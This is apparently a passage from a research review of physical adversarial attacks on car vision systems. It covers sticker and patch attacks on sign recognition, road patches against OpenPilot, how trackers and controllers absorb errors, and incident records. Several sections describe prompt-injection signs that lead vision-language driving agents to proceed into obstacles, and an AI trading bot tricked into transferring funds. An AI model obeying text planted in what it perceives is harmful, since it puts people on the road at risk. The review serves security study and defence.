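Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign. No attack worked on the same car's speed-limit function. One of the successes used the stickers of Eykholt's group, which had the lowest transfer rate reported in the original papers. The method of Jia and colleagues had the highest, at 89.8%, but did not work on any of the cars. Both successful attacks also failed when their patterns were computed with a different model. An attacker could not have reliably predicted from the original papers which pattern would work on which car.

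It is unclear why this one function was more vulnerable than many research models. Wang and colleagues speculate that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that long development cycles may have left it with an older design.

### Spatial memorisation

The team suspected that the cars had an advantage over a detector in a laboratory because they could remember a sign after it was gone. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as though the sign were still there, either displaying a speed limit on reaching the empty spot or keeping a stop sign on the display until they had passed it.

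The researchers named this design spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these systems store the type and position of a sign until the car has passed it, however long that takes. A new speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so the car has to detect the sign in advance and display the limit when it reaches the sign.

Spatial memorisation changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose the car gets n looks at a sign as it approaches, where a look is a stretch of video just long enough for the system to detect a sign and store it. Let p be the probability that the attack succeeds in any one look, and assume for the moment that the looks are independent. A hiding attack has to succeed in every look, because a single correct detection stores the sign. The probability of that is p multiplied by itself n times:

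P(hiding) = pⁿ

An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. It fails overall only if it fails in every look, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a vision system takes 20 independent looks at a scene during an approach, an attack that hides a sign must work in every look, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work in only one. A hiding attack that works in 90% of individual looks therefore succeeds on about 12% of approaches (0.9²⁰), whereas an appearing attack that works in only 10% of looks succeeds on about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). To succeed on half of all approaches, a hiding attack must work in 96.6% of looks, compared with 3.4% for an appearing attack.

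Real looks are not independent, because successive frames show the same sign in the same light from almost the same position. A detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. This correlation makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and appearing attacks less likely to. In the extreme case, where all 20 looks have the same outcome, they are equivalent to one look, and the two attacks succeed 90% and 10% of the time.

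Success also varies with distance, which makes hiding attacks harder. A pattern that always worked within 15 metres of the car and never worked between 15 and 30 metres would have an average success rate of 50% over the whole approach. It would always succeed as an appearing attack but always fail as a hiding attack, because the car would have stored the sign before the pattern took effect.

The metrics that Wang and colleagues propose, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, take distance into account. Divide the approach into k bands of equal length, and let fᵢ be the share of frames in band i in which the attack succeeds. With the symbols changed to match those above, the metrics are:

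SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(n/k)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(n/k)

The symbol ∏ means the terms for all the bands are multiplied. The number of looks is n = d/(v·t), where d is the distance from which the system can detect an unaltered sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time in which the system can store a detection. If the attack works equally well in every band, the two metrics reduce to the simple formulas. Both metrics still treat the looks as independent, so they correct for distance but not for correlation between frames.

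The value of n in a real car is uncertain. The cars stored signs that they had seen for one second, and a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds, so the researchers use two to five looks as an example. With five looks and p = 0.5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. But one second is only an upper limit on t, because the team tried nothing shorter. If a single frame from a camera running at 20 frames a second were enough, a car covering 30 metres at 40 km/h would get more than 50 looks. The team averaged its results over this whole range of t.

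They then reprinted the three hiding attacks, tested them outdoors in distance bands up to 30 metres, and applied the new metric. Even white-box attacks did badly. The method of Jia and colleagues hid a stop sign in 47.5% of frames on average, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and its SysHA score was 5.2%. The table gives the corresponding averages for transfer to six other research models, alongside the results on the cars.

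| Hiding attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Share of frames, six research models | SysHA, same six models | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

The average SysHA score of 12.6% is much closer than the published average of 51.6% to the 6.67% measured on the cars. The team takes this as a sign that spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the gap. But in the team's own tests, the one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks on it, so something else must have protected it, perhaps poor transfer of the attack patterns. The only function that the attacks defeated was also one that stored signs. For the remaining combinations, an observer in the car could not tell memorisation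 from poor transfer, because the dashboard does not show what the detector output for each frame.

### Limits of the four-car test

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems generous, because they assumed that one model can represent a whole brand and counted every car sold by the five listed brands, although they tested only four of the five models. Since the paper does not identify the vulnerable car, outsiders cannot repeat the test on it or check whether a software update has removed the weakness.

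Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that works half the time will fail all three runs one time in eight. However, the earlier tests of commercial cars that the team followed up had made only one attempt per attack, as the team confirmed with the researchers concerned. And because none of the 28 combinations produced a success, a general success rate near 50% is very unlikely.

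The slow driving probably made hiding harder. At 8 km/h a car takes more than 20 seconds to cover 50 metres, while at 56 km/h it takes about three. By the team's formula, the slower car has seven times as many chances to detect the sign. Hiding attacks might therefore do somewhat better on a road than they did on the roof. On the other hand, no map contains a sign newly put up in a car park, so the cars had to rely on their cameras. On a public road, a system that also used a map could have a second source for a sign that its camera missed.

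The attackers in this test also did unusually little to refine their patterns. They computed them on public models, put them up and did not revise them after seeing the result. By contrast, Harman's engineers screened 1,500 candidates before printing any, Tencent's adjusted a pattern according to the car's response, and McAfee's kept removing stickers from a sign while watching the display. Someone who owned or rented a car of the target model could do the same. The 6.67% success rate is therefore a fair estimate for a person who copies an attack from a published paper. The test supports the view that such attacks mostly fail on real products, but it is much weaker evidence about a patient attacker targeting a particular car.

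### Signs that are not there

Wang's team did not try appearing attacks on the cars, so only the formulas and measurements with research models supported the prediction that memorisation makes these attacks easier. In transfer attacks, the method of Zhao and colleagues scored 64.2% for appearing (SysAA) and 12.4% for hiding (SysHA). *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) had already described a successful appearing attack on a commercial product, in which a Mobileye 630 PRO driver-assistance device reported a traffic sign that was only an image projected from a drone.

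*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on two commercial cars of appearing attacks, which make a system detect a sign that isn't there. Some of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a detector takes for a particular sign. One picture imitated a 5 km/h limit and another a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon, taking the car away between passes to clear its memory, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The false signs appeared on the displays in 97% of passes.

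This fits the prediction but does not isolate the effect of memorisation. A stop-sign pattern made by the same method fooled eight research detectors in an average of 82.7% of simulated scenes, so a car might well report the false sign even without stored detections. Memorisation would matter more for a weaker pattern. At night, the stop-sign picture worked in only 47.8% of frames on a research model, but Ma and colleagues argue that a system with spatial memorisation would still report the sign every time. They did not test this on the cars. Like the earlier team, they did not name the brands.

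Misreading attacks such as McAfee's tape fall between hiding and appearing attacks. The tape has to work from far away if the car keeps the first reading it stores, but close up if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang's team pointed out this difference but did not test which rule the cars follow.

Manufacturers cannot easily remove the asymmetry between planting false signs and hiding real ones. A system could wait for several matching detections before storing a sign, which would make false signs harder to plant, but a hiding attack could then succeed even if the system detected the sign a few times. The attack images are also not yet very discreet. Ma's team surveyed 121 people, of whom 21% took the images for the real sign and only 41% thought them likely to appear in daily life. In both cars, the attack produced a symbol on a display, and the researchers did not test whether either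 car would brake in response.

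## Tests of complete driving systems

An attack that puts a wrong symbol on a car's dashboard does no harm unless the car also moves wrongly. One explanation for the rarity of attacks is defence in depth, meaning that a car has several independent safeguards and an attacker must get past all of them. If an attack gets past each of three independent safeguards one time in ten, it gets past all three one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same camera and model, an attack that fools the model may defeat them together.

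### What happens to one misread frame

A driving system that is already tracking a stop sign does not lose it when the detector misses the sign in a single frame. The detector passes its results to a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. A tracker usually starts a track after several detections in a row and deletes it only after a run of misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists some typical settings. Baidu's Apollo driving software starts a track after four detections and deletes it after six misses, while one research tracker deletes it after forty misses, or two seconds of video at 20 frames a second.

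Some cars combine the camera's results with lidar, radar or a detailed map. Lidar can detect a pedestrian the camera's model has missed. It is much less useful for reading the face of a sign, but the map may already contain the sign.

Next, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns them into steering and braking. Controllers limit how quickly the steering can change. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated the effect of this limit on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars. If one bad frame produced a command to turn the steering by 90 degrees, the steering could turn by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived. At 72 km/h, that would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

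The driver is the last safeguard in a driver-assistance system and takes about 2.5 seconds on average to react to a hazard. All these stages absorb brief errors well, so an attacker has to cause an error that lasts.

### Known attacks on stop signs

Wang and colleagues, whose lead researcher later ran the four-car test, tested whether published attacks could make a car run a stop sign. They paired three hiding attacks, by Eykholt's group, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues, with four detectors in five combinations. They printed the altered signs at full size, stood them at a roadside and filmed them from distances of 45 metres down to 4. The footage gave a detection rate for each of nine distance bands.

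They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly discarded detections of the sign to match those rates. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulator dropped 60% of the detections at that distance. The rest of the system used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot. They ran each combination ten times at each of three speeds between 40 and 56 km/h.

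The car stopped correctly in every run, although the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average. They mostly hid it at the wrong distances. At 48 km/h the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so an attack has to remove the sign from the tracker before the car gets that close. With Zhao and colleagues' method, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The frame-level averages also overstated the attacks' success. Against YOLO v2, the stickers of Eykholt's group had an average success rate of 71.2% over nine distance bands. But in the five bands beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 did not detect unaltered signs either, so the stickers did not cause those misses. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

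### Attacks designed for the whole system

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with two changes. The first concerns how large the sign looks to the camera. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with size

s = L · f / D

where f is the camera's focal length. For a car moving at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has roughly size s is proportional to 1/s². The car therefore gets four times as many frames with the sign about 30 pixels wide as with it about 60 pixels wide. Earlier researchers had sampled all sizes equally when computing their patterns, which gave too much weight to close views that last only a moment.

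The second change was to optimise only for distances at which hiding the sign could affect whether the car stops. This excludes distances too short for the car to stop in time and those too long for the detector to find the sign anyway. The table shows how often the simulated car ran the stop sign before and after both changes, in ten runs per row.

| Attack method | Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
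|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | YOLO v2 | 40 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 40 km/h | 0% | 40% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 48 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 40 km/h | 0% | 10% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 48 km/h | 0% | 80% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 56 km/h | 0% | 100% |

The redesigned attacks worked better on faster cars. A slow car can stop in a short distance, so the pattern has to keep working at close range, where the sign appears large and clear. The 10% result for YOLO v5 required an extra adjustment to smooth the pattern.

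The zeros in the table depend partly on how the simulated car brakes. When the team tried three tracker settings and two braking strengths at 56 km/h, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 18% of runs on average, all of them with gentle braking. At that speed, a car that brakes gently has to start braking about 36 metres from the line instead of 20, and the original attack hid the sign in nearly every frame at that range.

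The zero rates did not extend to pedestrians. A published T-shirt pattern, which the team evaluated on digitally altered video, led the simulated car to hit the wearer in about 47% of runs in its original form and 82% after a redesign.

The simulator dropped each detection independently, whereas a real detector's misses tend to come in runs. Such runs would delete more tracks, so the original attacks might do better on a road than they did in the simulator. Other conditions favored the attacks, since every attack was white-box and the simulated car had no lidar or map to check its camera against.

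### Agents that overrule their own models

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition for driving agents, which are complete programs that drive a car through a simulated town. Wong and colleagues attacked three of these agents, named TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing the agents' code. They computed patches using full access to each agent's vision model and placed the patches in the simulated streets.

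Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three agents, but patches meant to steer it off course failed on TCP and NEAT. The steering patches changed the path that each model predicted but had little effect on the steering itself. Both agents have a rule that steers the car towards the next GPS point on the route when the predicted path points too far from it. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the steering attack succeeded. NEAT stayed in its lane even without the rule, probably because its controller damped the change. TCP's rule alone makes a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

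This is unusually direct evidence for defence in depth, because the researchers ran the same attack with and without the safeguard. But a GPS route indicates only where the car should go, not whether the road is clear, so it provides no basis for overruling a false command to brake.

The agents are research programs, and the team knew of no product that uses them. The team also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches because simulated daylight bleached the colours and made the attacks hard to optimise. Sunlight on a real street would pose a similar problem for an attacker.

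In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) instead used small physical robots that follow a track at walking pace. Most of their attacks require the attacker to have already broken into the robot's software. The exception uses a projector to cast false lane lines on the track. Over ten runs, it shifted the steering by an average of 0.27 in the robot's own units, compared with 0.72 when the researchers overwrote the steering command directly. The experiment shows how false lane lines can alter the steering of a robot with a single camera and nothing to check it against, but not how well a car with more safeguards would resist.

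### A patch of dirty road

Sato and colleagues designed an attack on OpenPilot's lane centring, which detects lane lines with a camera and steers to stay between them. The attack had to work despite the steering limit and before the driver could intervene. To count as a success on a motorway, it had to push the car 0.735 metres sideways, enough to leave its lane, in less than the 2.5 seconds a driver needs to react.

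The attack uses a large sheet laid on the road and made to look like a dirty repair. Because the steering can change only slightly with each frame, the pattern has to bend the detected lane in many consecutive frames. Each small turn also changes the camera's next view. The researchers therefore simulated the car's motion while computing the pattern, so that later parts of it would work on a car already drifting off course.

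The researchers inserted the patch into video from 80 recorded driving scenes. It succeeded in at least 97.5% of them, taking 0.9 seconds on average. A patch 36 metres long worked in every scene, but one 12 metres long worked in only 66%. A pattern computed by the usual method of averaging over views, without simulating the car's motion, worked in half the scenes at 36 metres and in none at 12. As with the stop signs, the attack worked much better when its designers took the rest of the car into account.

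Tesla's reply to Tencent was that a driver can always take over. That argument is weaker here because the swerve is over before an average driver reacts. A driver who found the patch suspicious could still take over before reaching it, but in a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would, even for the most visible version.

The team also tested the other safeguards on a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot installed. They drove it at 45 km/h past cardboard boxes standing just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs under attack and never touched them without the attack. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane-detection model as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The Camry's automatic emergency braking never activated, perhaps because Toyota had set it to act only when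 a crash was almost certain. Cardboard also reflects radar weakly, so the car might have detected a concrete barrier more easily.

In the Camry test, the researchers put no patch on the road and instead fed the results of a simulated attack into OpenPilot after the lane-detection stage. They tested printed patches separately, on a paper road at one-twelfth scale with a stationary camera. The printed pattern produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed it for. Each step of the attack worked, but the researchers never ran all the steps together on a moving car. The attack also requires full knowledge of the target's software, which is publicly available for OpenPilot but not for most cars.

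### When several safeguards fail together

A different type of sensor should be harder to defeat than a second warning that uses the same camera. Wang and colleagues expect that checking the camera against lidar would make attacks harder, but they don't consider it a fundamental defence. They cite a 2021 study in which Yulong Cao and colleagues used a physical object to attack cameras and lidar at the same time.

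Safeguards can fail together even when nobody is attacking. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators identified distracted drivers as a primary cause, but the cars also failed to avoid large vehicles in their path.

To look for a technical cause, the researchers filmed a car with flashing emergency lights, using the cameras in a Tesla Model 3 and another maker's driver-assistance system, as well as five dashboard cameras. They then ran four publicly available detectors on the footage. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Tesla footage showed a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it rose and fell in time with the flashing and sometimes dropped below 0.4, low enough for many systems to discard the detection. In one frame, a detector's confidence was 0.03.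 The effect was strongest in the dark.

Three trackers failed to make up for the missed detections, although tracking had helped to defeat the attacks in the stop-sign tests. The timing of the flashes may explain the difference. One set of lights flashed about 1.3 times a second, or once every 18 frames on a camera recording 24 frames a second. If a detector lost the car for half of each cycle, it would miss about nine frames in a row, and Apollo deletes a track after six missed frames.

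Feldman and colleagues did not have access to the products' detection software, so they can't say that flashing lights caused the Tesla crashes. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency lights in some circumstances. Anyone can buy such lights, and the researchers suggest that an attacker could use them deliberately. In each crash, the car's software and its driver failed at the same time, so the crashes are stronger evidence about the safeguards than about attackers.

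### Newer designs

Carmakers are changing some of the parts that have provided this protection. Feldman and colleagues report that new semi-autonomous cars are moving to cameras alone, without radar or ultrasonic sensors. Research agents, by contrast, have become more likely to use lidar. Of the open-source CARLA agents that Wong and colleagues list, none of the five from 2019 to 2021 used it, while three of the four from 2022 and 2023 did.

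Another change is end-to-end driving, where a single trained system converts sensor data into a path or driving commands without separate stages for detection and planning. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such agents that use both cameras and lidar. Interfering with only the camera images reduced the agents' driving scores by up to 99%, even though the lidar data was intact. A second sensor protects a car only if the system can detect that the two disagree and rely on the correct one, and training a system to drive well in normal conditions may not teach it to do this.

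The attacks in this test were simulated blur, electronic interference and false objects added to the image files, not stickers or posters. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations, so a car that stops early and blocks the road scores very low without hitting anything.

### Models that read signs

Some newer driving agents use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, such as a description of the road and driving advice. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three of these models in the CARLA simulator, using only cameras. The researchers put patches on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. Computing each patch did not require the models' parameters,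 but it took about 6,000 queries.

With the patches, the models gave the unsafe advice the researchers wanted, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76% of frames. Without them, the models gave inappropriate advice in 3.8% to 6.3%. These are rates of bad advice, not crashes. The errors lasted for six to eight sampled frames in a row, or three to four seconds at two samples a second, which is longer than most trackers can compensate for.

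An attacker may be able to use a sign with ordinary words instead of an abstract pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for the wording, colours and placement most likely to change a model's decision, and found that the wording mattered most. In one example, a driving agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours.

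*CHAI* then tested printed signs, photographed with the camera of a small robot car whose way was blocked by another robot. GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with one beside it. InternVL, a smaller open model, was less affected, with rates of 17%, 54% and 42% respectively. One of GPT-4o's explanations included the risk of a crash but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go forward. *CHAI* reports results for research agents, not production cars, and assumes that the attacker knows the model's instructions.

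*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar attack that works without querying the target. Attacks that placed text in view of a camera-equipped ground vehicle succeeded more than 80% of the time, including at different distances and in different light.

Commands written on signs get around safeguards that worked against stickers. A tracker filters out readings that come and go, but the model reads the sign correctly in every frame. These attacks also transfer more easily between models, since many models can read the same words. A separate rule against driving into anything that lidar detects ahead would still stop the car. So would a driver, who can also read the sign and may question why it is there.

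In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared six detectors with five small vision-language models that can draw a box around a person. They computed a patch for each model and added it digitally to pictures of people. They counted only pictures in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey patch, so that covering the body would not count as a successful attack. The attacks succeeded against the vision-language models in 9% to 58% of these pictures and against the detectors in 18% to 78%.

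The two groups often failed differently. Most of the detectors usually returned no box, whereas three of the vision-language models almost always returned one in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues argue that a misplaced box is more dangerous because later stages can detect a missing box but can't tell a misplaced one from a correct one. The models also give no confidence score that a later stage could use to reject a misplaced box.

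The argument is plausible but was not tested on a complete system. Every picture contained exactly one person, so a missing box was always an error. On a road, an empty result is correct when nobody is there, and a car can't distinguish an empty road from a missed person without other information. A tracker that had already located the person, or a lidar, could expose either kind of failure. The finding is most worrying for a car that acts directly on a single model's output.

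### From simulators to the road

Simulators let researchers repeat a crash hundreds of times and switch off one safeguard to see whether it was what stopped an attack. Tests with small vehicles add the effects of real cameras, printing and light. These tests can show whether an error in one model affects steering or braking, and why. They can't show how likely an attack is to work on a particular car on the road, because that depends on private software, the car's sensors and settings such as how long its tracker keeps an object it no longer detects. A robot at walking pace also has almost no braking distance, which decided the outcome of the stop-sign tests.

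Tencent's lane markers and McAfee's tape remain the clearest examples of an altered object changing how a production car moved. Both affected driver-assistance systems on older cars, which had fewer ways to check the camera's output than a driverless taxi with lidar and detailed maps. Defence in depth therefore better explains the safety of vehicles that have more of these checks.

Most of the protection in these tests came from features that engineers had added to handle ordinary driving problems. Trackers cover gaps in detection, steering limits keep the car stable, and the GPS rules in TCP and NEAT correct the model's mistakes. Such features also have drawbacks in normal use. GPS rules can cause driving errors, and overly sensitive emergency braking will stop cars for no reason.

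Defences aimed at attackers have been less successful. Sato and colleagues tried five methods of cleaning up the camera image before lane detection. At settings that did not impair normal driving, the road patch still worked at least 99% of the time. Tesla told Feldman and colleagues that adversarial changes to the environment were "outside the scope of our bug bounty program", through which it rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. This gives outside researchers less reason to look for such attacks, though Tesla may still be working on the problem internally.

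Safeguards built for accidental errors can defeat someone who copies a pattern from a paper, as tests of the original stop-sign attacks showed. They offer less protection against an attacker who knows how they work. The redesigned attacks made the simulated car run the stop sign in about 70% of trials, even though the tracker, planner and brakes were unchanged. But the researchers who designed these attacks knew the detector's parameters and the car's braking distance, and they never tried the attacks on a production car.

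## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

Simulators and test tracks can show what an attacker could do to a car, but not whether anyone has tried. Evidence of attempts comes from public databases of AI failures, company logs, and surveys of people who build or protect machine-learning systems. These sources contain very few physical attacks. Either attackers rarely try, or people rarely notice and report their attacks. Determining which explanation is right requires knowing which attacks each source would have recorded.

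### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI. Journalists, users and researchers submit material to it (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). Each news article or other document becomes a "report", which editors attach to an "incident", their short account of a single event. An incident may have many reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gave totals of more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. By the end of July 2026, the numbering of incidents had reached 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

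*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. A crash caused by a doctored stop sign would qualify if someone had publicly described it.

Many other attacks would not count as incidents. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors would usually leave the event out. Likewise, a sticker that a car's tracker ignored would not be an incident, so the database probably misses most failed attacks. It may also miss people who use an attack to walk past a camera unrecognised, since they may have harmed nobody.

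The totals also don't measure how often something happens. Editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Many were from Kosovo because Atherton had searched the local press there. A similar search for altered signs or disguised number plates might produce a cluster of those. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the database relies on media reports and so probably understates the number of incidents.

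In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) give the closest thing to a count of relevant entries. They searched the database in August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Some of these results may not be attacks. The search could also have missed attacks, because a local newspaper writing about a driver who fooled a traffic camera would be unlikely to use either term.

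More recent entries also show few signs of physical attacks. Among the first 122 incidents in the 2026 batch, no title clearly describes one on machine vision. The closest concerns a fraud ring in Ahmedabad that reportedly used deepfakes to change the mobile number on a businessman's national identity record, though the title doesn't make clear whether a camera was involved. The batch does include other attacks on AI systems, such as instructions to an AI model hidden in a Brazilian court petition and a Morse code message that got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Editors evidently enter attacks on AI when someone reports them, so the database's rules alone are unlikely to explain why physical attacks are missing.

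Piao and colleagues matched 320 incidents from before 2025 to 47 AI companies. Model theft and adversarial examples, including digital ones, made up less than 10% of the incidents. More than half of the papers in academic security research covered adversarial examples, poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) or model extraction. None of these searches found a confirmed field case, but none checked the whole database against the four conditions for one.

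### Research filed beside accidents

Some entries in the database that look like attacks are research. Report 2294, for example, is IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), an article about a laboratory test of stop-sign stickers by Eykholt and colleagues.

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), the database's editors used this article as an example of something that is not an incident, because "the vulnerability has yet to be exploited". They introduced a separate category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. Under the 2026 rules, a paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable is an issue, and editors normally exclude proof-of-concept demonstrations from the incidents.

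The distinction between incidents and issues is easy to miss, because visitors can search both together and the text of the page for Report 2294 has no label marking it as an issue. Report 2316 is MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), which covers McAfee's experiment with tape on a speed-limit sign. Someone counting headlines could mistake the "hackers" for criminals, but they were researchers testing cars.

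A separate monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists an event closer to a field case. *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes how Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got Waymo's driverless taxis to stop by wearing a shirt with a stop sign on it. Carr meant to mislead a product in ordinary use, but was demonstrating the trick, and the monitor recorded no actual harm. The stunt shows that an appearing attack on a working robotaxi needed no optimised pattern, but it doesn't show that anyone has used such an attack to cause trouble.

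### Eight supposedly real attacks

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes case studies. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined how real such cases were. They took most of their examples from ATLAS and added well-known papers that claimed to describe practical or real-world attacks.

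The review counted an attack as real-world if it took place outside academia, against an organisation that did not want it, and with malicious intent. It excluded cases that no other source described in detail, and cases in which people had fooled a system by their own efforts alone, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. The second exclusion would probably cover someone who hid from a camera behind a mask, so the review provides little evidence about crude attacks.

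Eight cases remained. The table shows which of six possible reasons Raff and colleagues gave for thinking that each posed limited risk.

| Case | Reasons for limited risk |
|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware to get it past Cylance's antivirus software | Outsiders reported the flaw and the company acted on it |
| Copying a translation model by querying it | Academic setting; no malice; would not achieve a real attacker's goal |
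| Leak of a face-recognition company's code and training data | Outsiders reported the flaw and the company acted on it |
| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academic setting; would not achieve a real attacker's goal; easier alternatives |
| Getting past Proofpoint's spam filter | Would not achieve a real attacker's goal; outsiders reported the flaw and the company acted on it |
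| Deepfakes used to pass face checks at a Chinese tax office | Ordinary security measures could largely have prevented it |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None of the six |
| Sound played to fool a voice-recognition login | Academic setting; ordinary security measures; would not achieve a real attacker's goal |

At most one of the eight cases is a physical attack in the field. Only the hat is clearly a physical attack on machine vision, and researchers made it. Raff and colleagues point out that its patch worked much less well on other recognition models and that a conspicuous sticker on a hat attracts the attention the wearer wants to avoid. The tax fraud was malicious, but it may not have been a physical attack. The perpetrators stole photographs, animated them to pass as live faces, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues do not say whether the perpetrators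 held a screen up to a camera, which would be a physical attack, or fed the video directly into the system, which would not.

Some of the six reasons are better evidence about future attackers than others. An attack that misses its goal or is harder than the alternatives would also deter a criminal. But when outsiders report a flaw and the company acts on it, a criminal could have exploited it first, and Raff and colleagues accept that attackers would have had both the means and a motive.

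Some researchers suggest that real attacks are rare because white-box access is hard to get. In a realistic test they cite, attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. They don't expect this protection to last, because as companies fix their ordinary security problems, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

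Raff and colleagues also show why the frequency of attacks matters to a company choosing its defences. A model trained to resist attacks usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to the resistant model. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that all errors cost the same. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, which simplifies to 1 − A + pA. The resistant model's error rate is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when

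z = pA

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the company should accept a loss of accuracy of up to 0.95 percentage points. If one input in a million is an attack, the limit falls to about 0.0001 points. Errors caused by attackers may do more harm than ordinary ones, and if they do a thousand times as much, the limit at that rate rises to about 0.1 points. A carmaker that believes attacks are very rare therefore has little reason to protect against them, unless each one would be catastrophic.

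### A search through phishing pages

Incident databases contain only what somebody chose to make public. To see what a company encounters privately, Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. The detector analyses images of web pages, for example to recognise company logos, so an adversarial pattern could in principle defeat it.

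In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as too uncertain to decide automatically. Two of the researchers searched these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. They then tried to work out what had confused the detector in each.

The tricks were simple. Twenty-five pages altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 used cropping. Others stretched the logo or left it out. Phishers have used some of these methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had computed a pattern from a model's gradients. They said they could not be certain, because they could not tell from an image how it was made and the only sure test would be to ask the attacker.

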